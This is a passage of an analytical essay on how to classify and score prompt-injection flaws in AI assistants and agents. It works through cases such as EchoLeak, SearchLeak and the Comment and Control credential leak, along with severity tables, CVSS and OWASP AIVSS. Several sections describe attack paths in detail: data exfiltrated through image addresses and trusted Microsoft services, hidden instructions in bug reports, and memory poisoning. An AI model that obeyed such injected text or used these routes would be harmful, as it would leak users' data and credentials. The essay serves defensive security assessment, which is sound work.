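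The ranking doesn't help with individual reports either. OWASP kept prompt injection first in its 2026 edition, even though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes few recorded cases. The other categories, which SC Media lists, can be more useful to a triager. "Excessive agency", for example, describes the order leak better than "prompt injection" does, because the shop gave the assistant more access than the visitor should have had.

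### Hard cases

| Case | Author of the text | Authority used | Boundary crossed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system prompt | User | User's own | Only if the prompt holds a real secret | Usually a bypass |
| Injecting text into one's own session | User | User's own | No | Bypass at most |
| Free coding help from a shop assistant | User | The shop's paid access to the model | No | Off-topic output |
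| A promised refund or one-dollar car | User | None | No | Content issue |
| A bypass saved in shared memory | Another user | The later user's | Yes | Structural flaw |
| A bypass that leads to a tool call | User | The tool's account | If the account has more rights than the user | Depends on the account |

**System prompt extraction.** Developers often tell a model to keep its system prompt secret, so a user who gets the model to print it has bypassed a guardrail. Whether the user has also crossed a trust boundary depends on what the prompt contains. If it contains only instructions about tone and topic, the user has gained nothing that matters for security, though the wording may still have commercial value. NIST treats prompt theft as a privacy attack and cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 per cent of prompts for some models and datasets. Because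 prompts can be extracted this easily, a developer who puts a database password in one has created a structural flaw, and the fix is to store the password elsewhere.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems excludes prompt extraction but covers the extraction of another user's input. Security engineer John Russell ran into such limits after reporting four findings in Copilot, including a leaked system prompt. Microsoft replied that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by HackingPassion. According to TecnetOne, Russell countered that a rival assistant had refused the same inputs. That suggests the rival had stronger guardrails against those inputs, but it doesn't show that Copilot's leak gave Russell any new authority.

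When a user hides an instruction in a document, uploads it, and watches the assistant follow it, the user is both attacker and victim. Although this resembles indirect injection, the user could have typed the instruction directly. The finding becomes serious if the reporter can show how somebody else could deliver the document.

Sometimes an outsider wrote the text, but the vendor thinks the user has agreed to trust it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a programming assistant that followed instructions placed in a file name. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because its Workspace Trust feature, which asks users whether they trust a project folder, should deal with it. If trusting a folder means giving whoever wrote its files the user's authority, the attacker crossed no security boundary. But a programmer who agrees to open a project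 may not expect a file name to act as a command.

A visitor who gets the furniture shop's assistant to debug a program is spending the shop's money, because the shop pays for the model's output. In that limited sense, the visitor uses the shop's authority. But the shop already lets any visitor spend its money by chatting about sofas, so the visitor crosses no boundary. A cap on messages per visitor would limit the cost whatever the visitor typed. The rewording test is therefore misleading on its own here, because a design change helps even though there is no injection flaw. If there is no cap and a visitor can run up an enormous bill, the missing cap is worth reporting as a separate flaw.

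**A promised refund or one-dollar car.** In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, told its chatbot to agree with everything and call each offer legally binding. The chatbot then agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, but no sale followed. The finding is a content issue because the chatbot only produced text and did not change a price or create an order.

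A chatbot's words alone can still cost a company money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. It held the company responsible for all the information on its website and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

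Even after the ruling, a chatbot's false promise isn't an injection flaw. Jake Moffatt, the customer, asked an honest question and reasonably relied on the answer. A visitor who dictates the terms of a one-dollar sale would find it much harder to show reasonable reliance. Air Canada's assistant was inaccurate, which is a problem for the company's product and legal teams. The assessment would change if a chatbot could issue refunds and a customer persuaded it to issue one that company rules forbade. The customer would then have used the company's authority to move money, and a check in the refund tool would stop the payment.

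A guardrail bypass becomes a structural flaw when the assistant saves it in memory that other users share. Suppose a user persuades an assistant to ignore a rule, and the assistant saves a note about this. If only that user's later sessions read the note, it is still a bypass, though a lasting one. If a whole team shares the memory, a colleague's session will read text that somebody else wrote and may act on it with the colleague's permissions. Invicti points out that an injection saved this way affects every later interaction that reads from the memory.

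An outsider can also write to an assistant's private memory. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These prompts cross a boundary because a company has no right to add to the memory of a stranger's assistant. The result may be only a biased product recommendation. The type of vulnerability therefore doesn't determine its severity, since a structural flaw can be minor and a bypass can be severe.

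Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates an attack that used a travel booking agent's tool calls to leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. The attacker could not have read other people's card details or set prices without the agent, so the attack used authority that the agent had and the attacker lacked. An assessor who saw only a user getting a model to break its rules would misclassify this as a guardrail bypass instead of a structural injection flaw.

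By contrast, if a user talks a programming agent on their own laptop into deleting their own files, the agent has done only what the user could have done by hand. Russell's findings included running commands inside Copilot's *sandbox*, an isolated area meant for that purpose. The same reasoning applies there as long as the commands can't reach anything outside it.

### Is injection a vulnerability or a limit of language models?

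Some security specialists think "prompt injection" is the wrong name for most of the flaws reported under it. Thacker (2025), a bug bounty hunter, estimates in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95 per cent of cases the injection only delivers the attack, and the vulnerability is whatever the system lets the model's output do. Thacker's example is an assistant that reads a user's email. An attacker writes a message telling the assistant to send out a summary of the mailbox, and the summary can leave by three routes.

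- The assistant displays an image from the attacker's website, with the summary in the image's address. The developer can stop this by loading images only from approved sites.
- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The developer can require the user to approve outgoing messages.
- The assistant visits a web address that contains the summary. The developer can let it open only addresses that the user supplied.

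Each fix closes one route and leaves the others open, which supports Thacker's claim that these are three bugs. Programmes that see "prompt injection" in all three reports may close two as duplicates, and Thacker says bug hunters have lost money this way. The fixes aren't equally strong, though, because approval depends on users reading what they approve. Willison thinks it's unfair to leave such security decisions to them.

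*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) compares prompt injections to malware. Malware is an inherent risk of any computer that runs whatever software its owner chooses, so researchers share new samples publicly and don't report each one to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability. On this view, blocking one prompt and calling the problem fixed gives users false confidence, and private reports should concern the design of an agent, which a vendor can change.

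There is good evidence that blocking prompts doesn't work for long. Willison discusses an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which marks untrusted text to set it apart, let through 28 per cent of fixed attacks and 99 per cent of adapted ones. Resilient Cyber also reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

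The best case for calling prompt injection a vulnerability starts with SQL injection, which nobody objects to calling one. Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, answers Thacker that both arise from the same mistake, mixing instructions with data. A weakness is still a vulnerability when it has to be tolerated. The Pope's closeness to thousands of strangers, for example, is a vulnerability even though his work requires it. Miessler also worries that calling a weakness "inherent" leads people to see it as unavoidable and stop looking for designs that avoid it.

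Some research gives this side reason for hope. Willison summarises work that traces injection to "role confusion", in which a model mistakes the source of a piece of text, partly because of the text's style. When the researchers rewrote injected text to look less like the format the model expected from the supposed source, the average attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Developers can't use this as a defence because attackers control the injected text, but the result identifies a measurable fault that better training might reduce.

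Both sides are partly right, as the conventional distinction between types of weakness and individual vulnerabilities shows. A model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data is a type of weakness, like SQL injection (CWE-89). It is present in every product built on such a model, including a chatbot with no tools or private data. An individual vulnerability also requires something for the attacker to gain, which depends on the product. Miessler accepts this for bounty programmes, agreeing that reporters should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact. The two sides therefore disagree little about how to triage a report. Both would consider a report titled "prompt injection" incomplete if it demonstrated no effect, and Thacker advises reporters to name the effect instead, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

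The remaining disagreement concerns systems where the model's judgement is the product. Thacker concedes that injection can be a vulnerability on its own in an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs can tell the analyst to ignore a break-in, and Thacker sees no way to prevent this except having a person review everything. That slightly overstates the problem, because a developer could keep a conventional alarm system running and let the model add alerts but never dismiss them. The attacker could then no longer silence the conventional system's alarms. But the company would get back all the false alarms it bought the AI analyst to remove, and might reasonably decide to accept the flaw instead.

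## How severe is an injection flaw?

The severity of an injection flaw depends on the system it affects. The same sentence can make one assistant recommend the wrong sofa and another give an attacker access to a user's mailbox. An assessor therefore has to trace the attacker's text through the whole system, from where an outsider writes it to the harm it causes.

### Following the text through the system

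Suppose the furniture shop's assistant reads product reviews, and a stranger posts a review with instructions hidden in it. Anyone can post a review for free, so it is easy to get instructions to the model. Their effect depends on what the shop has connected to the model.

If the assistant can only answer questions, the stranger can at most make it give a bad recommendation. If it can also see the current customer's orders, the hostile review and the customer's address end up in the same sequence of tokens. The stranger isn't part of the conversation and can't read the reply, so they need another way to get the address out, such as an image that the customer's browser loads from the stranger's website, with the address written into the request. If the assistant can issue refunds, the stranger can do damage without extracting any data, but they would gain very little if the refund tool pays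 only to the card used for the order.

Limits between the injection and the harm lower the severity if they hold regardless of what the model outputs. A $50 cap in the refund tool's code meets this condition, but the same cap in the system prompt doesn't, because the model may follow the instructions in the review instead. Human approval falls in between, since a clerk may stop a $5,000 refund but approve a small one that looks like the other forty that morning.

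An assistant often has several inputs that an attacker can use and several outputs through which an attack can do harm. The severity rating should be based on the worst complete path from input to output that an attacker can realistically use. Closing one output may therefore lower the rating only to that of the next-worst path.

### A quick check for data theft

Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a quick test for one common kind of attack path. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison counts loading an image or displaying a clickable link as a way to send data out, so an assistant without an email tool can still have all three.

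The check is easy to apply and has a good record. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak, which Aim Security had disclosed, an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Vendors usually fixed the earlier vulnerabilities by blocking the route attackers used to send data out.

The trifecta also covers dangers that no single vendor created. Users of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, can combine one company's email reader with another's web browser. Each tool may be secure on its own, so neither vendor has a flaw to score.

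It misses harm that doesn't involve stealing data. Getting the travel agent to book a trip for $0 didn't require a way to send data out, though that was only part of the attack. The prompts that Microsoft found planting advice in assistants' memories can bias later answers without any data leaving. An assessor who looks only for outgoing messages could also miss the order leak, where the attacker is the user and receives the data in the assistant's ordinary reply.

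The trifecta also gives only a yes-or-no answer. A shopping list and a hospital's patient records both count as private data, so the trifecta can show that an attack path exists but not how serious it is.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI systems. Its security staff use the table as a guideline and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. For prompt injection, Microsoft distinguishes three outcomes.

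| What the injection allows | Severity |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, with some user interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influencing or manipulating the generated output only | No security rating; assessed separately as a content issue |

The same three outcomes apply to *input perturbation*, which means altering an otherwise valid input so that a model produces an incorrect output. Microsoft rates the remaining types by how sensitive the exposed information is.

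| Finding | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model's design or weights through its answers | Critical | Important | Low |
| Reconstructing training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Inferring sensitive details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Extracting another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Inferring whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
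| Inferring sensitive properties of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |

Microsoft now excludes the extraction of system prompts, but its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), which introduced the original classification, listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability type. It also covered tampering with a model during training, which the undated revision omits.

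In 2023, Microsoft counted an injected command as an injection flaw if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, unless only the attacker saw the result. The revised definition requires a specific security impact. The revision also adds a list of content issues, from hate speech to weapons information, which Microsoft classes as in or out of scope but does not rate for severity.

The injection rows are easy to apply because they depend on two facts, what the attacker gained and whether the victim had to do anything. They don't account for how much the attacker gained. In the order leak, a visitor obtains another user's data and nobody else has to act. Read literally, the table rates that Critical even if the visitor can only get one sofa order, a finding that scores 6.9 (Medium) under CVSS v4.0.

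### EchoLeak from end to end

The EchoLeak flaw let an outsider's email extract company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a good test of path analysis because Microsoft had placed defences at several points. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account.

| Stage | What the attacker used | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | An email to any employee who uses Copilot | A classifier for injected prompts, which missed instructions written like an ordinary business request |
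| Data within reach | The emails and files that the employee could read | Nothing kept the outsider's text apart from internal material |
| Way out | An image address in Copilot's reply, with the stolen data inside it | A link filter that missed one way of writing links, and a list of permitted websites that included a usable Microsoft service |
| Approval | None needed | None |

The severity depended on how the data got out. Once the attacker had got past the classifier and the link filter, Copilot would display a link containing the data, but the employee still had to click it. Under Microsoft's table, that would be rated Important. An image removes the need to click because the browser loads it automatically. The browser blocked images from unknown websites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the permitted list would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data along. This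 raised the rating from Important to Critical through ordinary web features and required nothing new from the model.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before publication on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence of attacks. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents, tying access to where text came from, tightening the list of permitted websites, and improving the filter. Improving the filter is the weakest of these measures, because the attack had already got past a filter through rewording.

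GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces two official scores under CVSS 3.1, one from Microsoft and one from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
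| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| **Score** | **9.3 (Critical)** | **7.5 (High)** |

NVD and Microsoft agree on how easy the attack is and how much confidential data it exposes. They differ on integrity and on *Scope*, a version 3.1 metric that version 4.0 replaced with separate ratings for subsequent systems. Changing only Scope raises NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, changing only integrity raises it to 8.2, and changing both gives Microsoft's 9.3.

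Neither party published its reasons. The Scope rating probably depends on whether the employee's mailbox and files count as part of Copilot or as separately protected systems that Copilot was allowed to access, and either reading is defensible. Microsoft's Low rating for integrity is harder to justify, since the description mentions only disclosure of information. That rating may reflect the attacker's control over Copilot's reply.

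Both assessors also chose None for user interaction, although the attack ran only after the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. "Zero-click" means the employee did nothing unusual. CVSS v4.0 would let an assessor record the employee's question as Passive interaction.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA also changed its assessment. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first recorded the technical impact as partial, and GCVE's copy lists it as total three days later.

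### One click, three different labels

A year later, the security company Varonis found a similar attack path in Copilot's enterprise search and named it SearchLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that a link to a genuine Microsoft address contained a query telling Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. A timing fault let the browser request the image before Microsoft's filter had run. A permitted Bing service then fetched the address, so the data left through a trusted Microsoft service, as with EchoLeak. The stolen data could include one-time login codes that were still valid.

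Under Microsoft's table, SearchLeak would be Important because the victim had to click once, but Microsoft labelled it Critical, with a CVSS score of 6.5. Two other Copilot flaws, recorded in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), make the pattern even stranger.

| Flaw | User interaction | Attack Complexity | Impact | CVSS 3.1 | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
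| CVE-2026-26133 | Required | Low | Confidentiality High, integrity Low | 7.1 | Important |
| SearchLeak | Required | Low | Confidentiality High | 6.5 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Required | High | Confidentiality High | 5.3 | Critical |

The flaw with the highest score has the lowest label, so a security team would fix these flaws in a different order depending on whether it sorted them by score or by label. Microsoft may have considered a factor that isn't in the table or the vectors, such as the value of the exposed data, but the records contain no explanation for the mismatch.

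SearchLeak requires a click, which accounts for less than half of the gap between its score of 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3, although The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's score to the click. EchoLeak would have scored 8.2 if it had needed a click and Microsoft had left every other rating the same. The remaining 1.7 points come from Scope and integrity, which Microsoft rated lower for SearchLeak even though both attacks took mail and files from the same product family.

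### A coding agent that strangers can write to

*Comment and Control*, disclosed in April 2026, is a prompt injection attack carried out through the automated jobs of software projects. It worked against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub running on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job when, for example, somebody proposes a change to a project's code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits the security engineer Aonan Guan with the discovery, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

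Outsiders can inject instructions through the title of a proposed change or the text of a bug report or comment. The agent has to read that text to do its work. It can execute commands on a machine that also holds the project's access keys, and it then posts its findings back to GitHub, where the attacker can read them. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, describes agents publishing the keys in this way.

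Several limits affect how severe this is for a particular project. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that run on changes proposed from an outsider's copy of the code, although some projects override this. GitHub's own agent also removed secrets from the commands' environment, scanned new code for keys, and restricted network access, but Guan got past all three protections. The network restriction could not have helped much, because the agent needed access to GitHub and the secrets left through GitHub.

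GitHub's agent also started only after someone at the project assigned it the bug report. But the hostile instructions were invisible in the normal view, so that person approved a request that looked harmless. An assessor should record the interaction but treat it as a weak safeguard.

Anthropic rated its case 9.4 (Critical). GitHub at first closed the report on its agent, saying the issue "does not present a significant security risk". The attack paths differed slightly, but both exposed working credentials publicly. securityv0's *The Incident* (2026) notes that none of the three cases received a CVE, so outsiders have no official records to compare.

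Anthropic responded by blocking the command Guan had used to list the keys, but Guan replied that another command gives the same result. Allowing only the commands a code reviewer needs would be a stronger fix. Keeping the keys off that machine, where the job permits it, would leave none there for an attacker to steal.

### Attacks that work some of the time

These accounts describe attacks that worked. Many injections work only occasionally, and a vendor may feel entitled to mark them down. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

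$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 3 per cent per try, an attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

| Success per try | Chance within 10 tries | Chance within 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

This is why Willison dismisses products that advertise stopping 95 per cent of attacks. If each attack independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 59 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

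The attacker may not have to repeat the attack, because an employee's ordinary questions can trigger it many times. Suppose a hostile email sits in an employee's mailbox, the assistant retrieves it for 30 per cent of the employee's questions, and the model follows its instructions in 10 per cent of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 3 per cent of questions. An employee who asks 20 questions a day gives that one email 100 chances to succeed in a working week.

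Those tries aren't really independent, though, because the email never changes and people ask similar questions. The true chance can therefore be much higher or lower than it would be if they were independent.

Repeating a message doesn't help an attacker if the system responds identically every time, as a fixed filter does. Differences between targets have a similar effect. If 3 per cent of companies have a setting that always lets an attack through and the rest always block it, the average success rate is 3 per cent. Sending 100 emails to one randomly chosen company then has a 3 per cent chance of success, while sending one email to each of 100 companies has a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. For a given average rate, such differences always make the formula overstate the risk to a randomly chosen target. The formula also overstates the risk when a vendor cuts attackers off.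 If an account loses access after five tries, an attack with a 3 per cent success rate has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding.

An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. In the October 2025 tests of published defences, estimating *p* from the fixed attacks would have badly understated the danger from adapted attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to triage. Someone who tries an attack with a 3 per cent success rate ten times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, so "could not reproduce" is weak evidence after ten tries. Even 100 straight failures don't quite rule out a 3 per cent success rate. A reporter's figures are also imprecise. Three successes in 100 tries are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so the attacker might need as few as 34 tries or more than 480 for a 95 per cent chance of at least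 one success.

CVSS has no metric for success rate, and Attack Complexity is a poor substitute. The base vectors of SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299 differ only in Attack Complexity, and the High rating lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.3. In v4.0, Attack Complexity is even less related to reliability because it depends on the built-in defences an attack must overcome. EchoLeak defeated several such defences, and both of its assessors rated its Attack Complexity Low under v3.1. An assessor using v4.0 could reasonably choose High without believing the attack is any less reliable.

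If an attacker can retry easily without being noticed, a low success rate is a poor reason to lower the rating. The assessor can score the attack path on the assumption that a patient attacker will succeed, then record the success rate, the number of tries used to measure it, and anything that limits further tries.

### Scoring paths in a health-care system

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* tries to assign numbers to whole attack paths. It models an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and coordinates other tools. Each path is part of an *attack-defence tree*, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it below, and defences attached to the steps they make harder.

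The method borrows ratings from published CVEs that resemble each step and calculates the step's exploitability with the CVSS 3.1 formula:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

Each metric contributes a fixed weight, and a higher result means an easier attack. The path takes the highest value when the attacker has alternatives, because one easy route is enough, and the lowest when several steps must all succeed. Impact counts only once, at the goal.

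To alter medical guidance through an injection, an attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do this, such as stealing an account or an access key. The easiest is taking over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. Delivering the injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. A High impact on integrity adds 3.60, and the total rounds up to 7.5.

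Many of the system's other paths also score 7.5. Under version 3.1, an attack gets this score if it works over a network, is simple, needs no account or help from the victim, leaves Scope unchanged and has one High impact. NVD's score for EchoLeak comes from the same calculation, so a leaked mailbox and a corrupted treatment plan get the same score. The paper warns against treating equal scores as equal risks, and puts more weight on how far each defence lowers the scores.

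| Defence | Exploitability of the path | Score with the same impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Guardrails and stricter handling of prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Securing all five ways to control the input | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Both, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Securing the entry points looks like the best single defense here, but EchoLeak shows why that ranking doesn't apply to every system. Its attacker didn't need to steal an account or take over a computer, because anyone can email an employee. Strong passwords and secure laptops would not have closed that path. The tree does include indirect injection, for instance through a poisoned medical knowledge base, but it places the same five preconditions before that attack.

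The paper assumes that guardrails help, but nobody measured how often injections got through. It changes Attack Complexity from Low to High when a system has guardrails, which lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22 regardless of how well they work.

The paper uses exploitability to estimate likelihood, but its rules for combining steps are also a poor guide to likelihood. If a path has two independent steps that each succeed 50 per cent of the time, it works 25 per cent of the time, but taking the lower value gives 50 per cent. If an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent, but taking the highest value gives only 20 per cent.

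Human approval adds nothing to the score in the last row because another step is already harder. The paper still recommends it as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions, although it puts approval in the highest of its four cost levels. The recommendation is a better guide than the score, because a clinician who checks a changed prescription can stop it even if the attacker used a route that isn't on the tree.

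## Does a scoring system built for AI agents do better?

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to how much the affected agent can do. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, as the project's leader, Huang (2026), announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The project expected to publish version 1.0 during 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Version 0.8 was still current in July, when Westcott (2026) reviewed it in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*.

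### The formula

The calculation has two steps:

$$\text{uplift} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{uplift}) \times M$$

CVSS here is the v4.0 base score, and the first bracket is the difference between that score and 10. *F* is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each of which must be 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0, and it determines how much of that difference the uplift covers. OWASP calls the uplift the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS).

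| Factor | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can make changes, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of a database |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions and retrieval | Plain language drives planning and tool use |
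| Context | No outside signals | Narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | Fixed behaviour | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example by tool | Can take on other roles while running |
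| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

*T*, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to 1.00, because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

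*M*, the mitigation factor, is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The default is 1.00. The result uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

### One injection, two assistants

Suppose a stranger emails hidden instructions to an employee, whose mail assistant reads them while answering an ordinary question. In one company the assistant can only read mail and answer questions, and its replies can't load images or display links. There, the stranger can make an answer wrong but can't get any data out. In another company the assistant can also email anyone and pay suppliers from the company's account, without approval.

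The attack is equally easy in both companies, and the CVSS ratings differ only in impact. The read-only assistant gets Low for integrity and None for the other impact metrics. The agent gets High for confidentiality and integrity.

Both assistants use the same model, so they score the same on seven of the ten factors, which add up to 2.5 for each assistant. The read-only assistant gets another 0.5 for Language and nothing for Autonomy or Tools. The agent gets 1.0 for each of those three factors.

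| | Read-only assistant | Agent that emails and pays |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS v4.0 base score | 5.3 (Medium) | 8.6 (High) |
| Factor sum | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Uplift, with a known exploit | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| **AIVSS v0.8** | **6.7 (Medium)** | **9.3 (Critical)** |

AIVSS moves the agent into the Critical band, which seems right for a flaw that lets a stranger spend the company's money. But it narrows the gap between the two assistants from 3.3 points under CVSS to 2.6. The read-only assistant gets the larger increase because its base score is further below the maximum.

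Most of the difference between the two final scores also comes from CVSS. If both assistants had a base score of 5.3, the agent would score 7.8, only 1.1 points above the read-only assistant.

### What changed from version 0.5

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP said it deliberately weighted the two equally, on the principle that the flaw and the agent around it matter equally. With the factor sums above, that formula gives the read-only assistant 4.0 and the agent 6.8, so both are Medium.

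Averaging can lower a severe flaw's score. In one of OWASP's examples, a malicious contribution to an open-source library gives the attacker control of the whole host computer when the agent starts. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.3, but OWASP gave it a factor sum of only 1.0 because the agent's abilities did little to make the takeover worse. Averaging the two gives 5.15, and the threat multiplier of 0.97 brings the final score to 5.0 (Medium). Under version 0.8, the same example scores 9.7.

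OWASP now calls the CVSS score a floor and the agent's abilities a "force multiplier". It says the new version incorporates more than 1,000 public comments, but doesn't say which of them led it to drop the average. Version 0.8 also replaces a planning factor with the Language factor and adds the mitigation factor. The threat multiplier now applies only to the uplift, and its value for a theoretical flaw is 0.50, down from the 0.91 suggested in version 0.5.

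The old formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August 2026 study of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used it to turn a CVSS score of 8.9 into an AIVSS score of 6.3. That result implies a factor sum of 4.0, which would give 9.3 under version 0.8. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether an AIVSS score of 6.3 means a moderate flaw or a critical one.

The mitigation factor also undermines the floor, because it multiplies the whole score, not just the uplift. With strong safeguards, the highest possible score is 6.7, so even a flaw that gives an outsider full control can't rate above Medium. OWASP set the factor's minimum at 0.67 because it thinks no safeguard can remove all the risk. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

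### Evidence for the weights

OWASP offers no data to support weighting the ten factors equally. It said that the version 0.5 team chose the three-point scale to make ratings repeatable, and that the team rated its example scenarios by discussing which factors mattered most.

Version 0.8 adds a December 2025 survey that asked contributors to rank ten categories of agent risk. OWASP calls the results an "external validation signal", although the respondents had worked on the project. They ranked categories of risk, so their answers can't show how much weight the formula should give autonomy relative to, say, poor logging. They also put goal and instruction manipulation among the three most severe categories, while OWASP's worked example of it has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. The example covers one fairly mild scenario, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the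 comparison gives the formula little support.

OWASP uses that example to show what AIVSS adds. An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals through conversation until the assistant gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP takes the difference to mean that the agent's abilities are the main source of risk.

Two of the ratings behind these scores look wrong. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker must hold a conversation, but in CVSS this metric covers only what people other than the attacker have to do. With User Interaction set to None, the base score is 6.3. OWASP also gives the assistant 1.0 for Self-modification because its goals shift, although OWASP's table gives 1.0 only to agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. With both corrections, the AIVSS score is 8.5, and the increase from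 CVSS to AIVSS is 2.2 points instead of 5.0.

The factor ratings are unstable too. The malicious library example had a factor sum of 1.0 in version 0.5 and 6.5 in version 0.8, for essentially the same attack. The sum rose because the team changed its ratings of features such as opacity and coordination with other agents. The replacement of one factor can't explain the increase, because the new Language factor is 0.0 in that example.

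Version 0.8 no longer averages the flaw's score with the agent's, but *F* divided by 10 is still an average of the ten factors, so a decisive factor can have little effect on the score. For the payment agent, lowering Autonomy from 1.0 to 0.0 reduces the score by only 0.14, even though requiring a person to approve every payment and message might stop the attack. An assessor could also record the approval as a mitigation, but that would count one safeguard twice.

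OWASP partly addresses this by publishing the factor ratings alongside the score and listing the most important factors for each category of risk. For tool misuse, these are Autonomy, Tools and Language. The list can help a team choose a fix, but it doesn't affect how the score is calculated.

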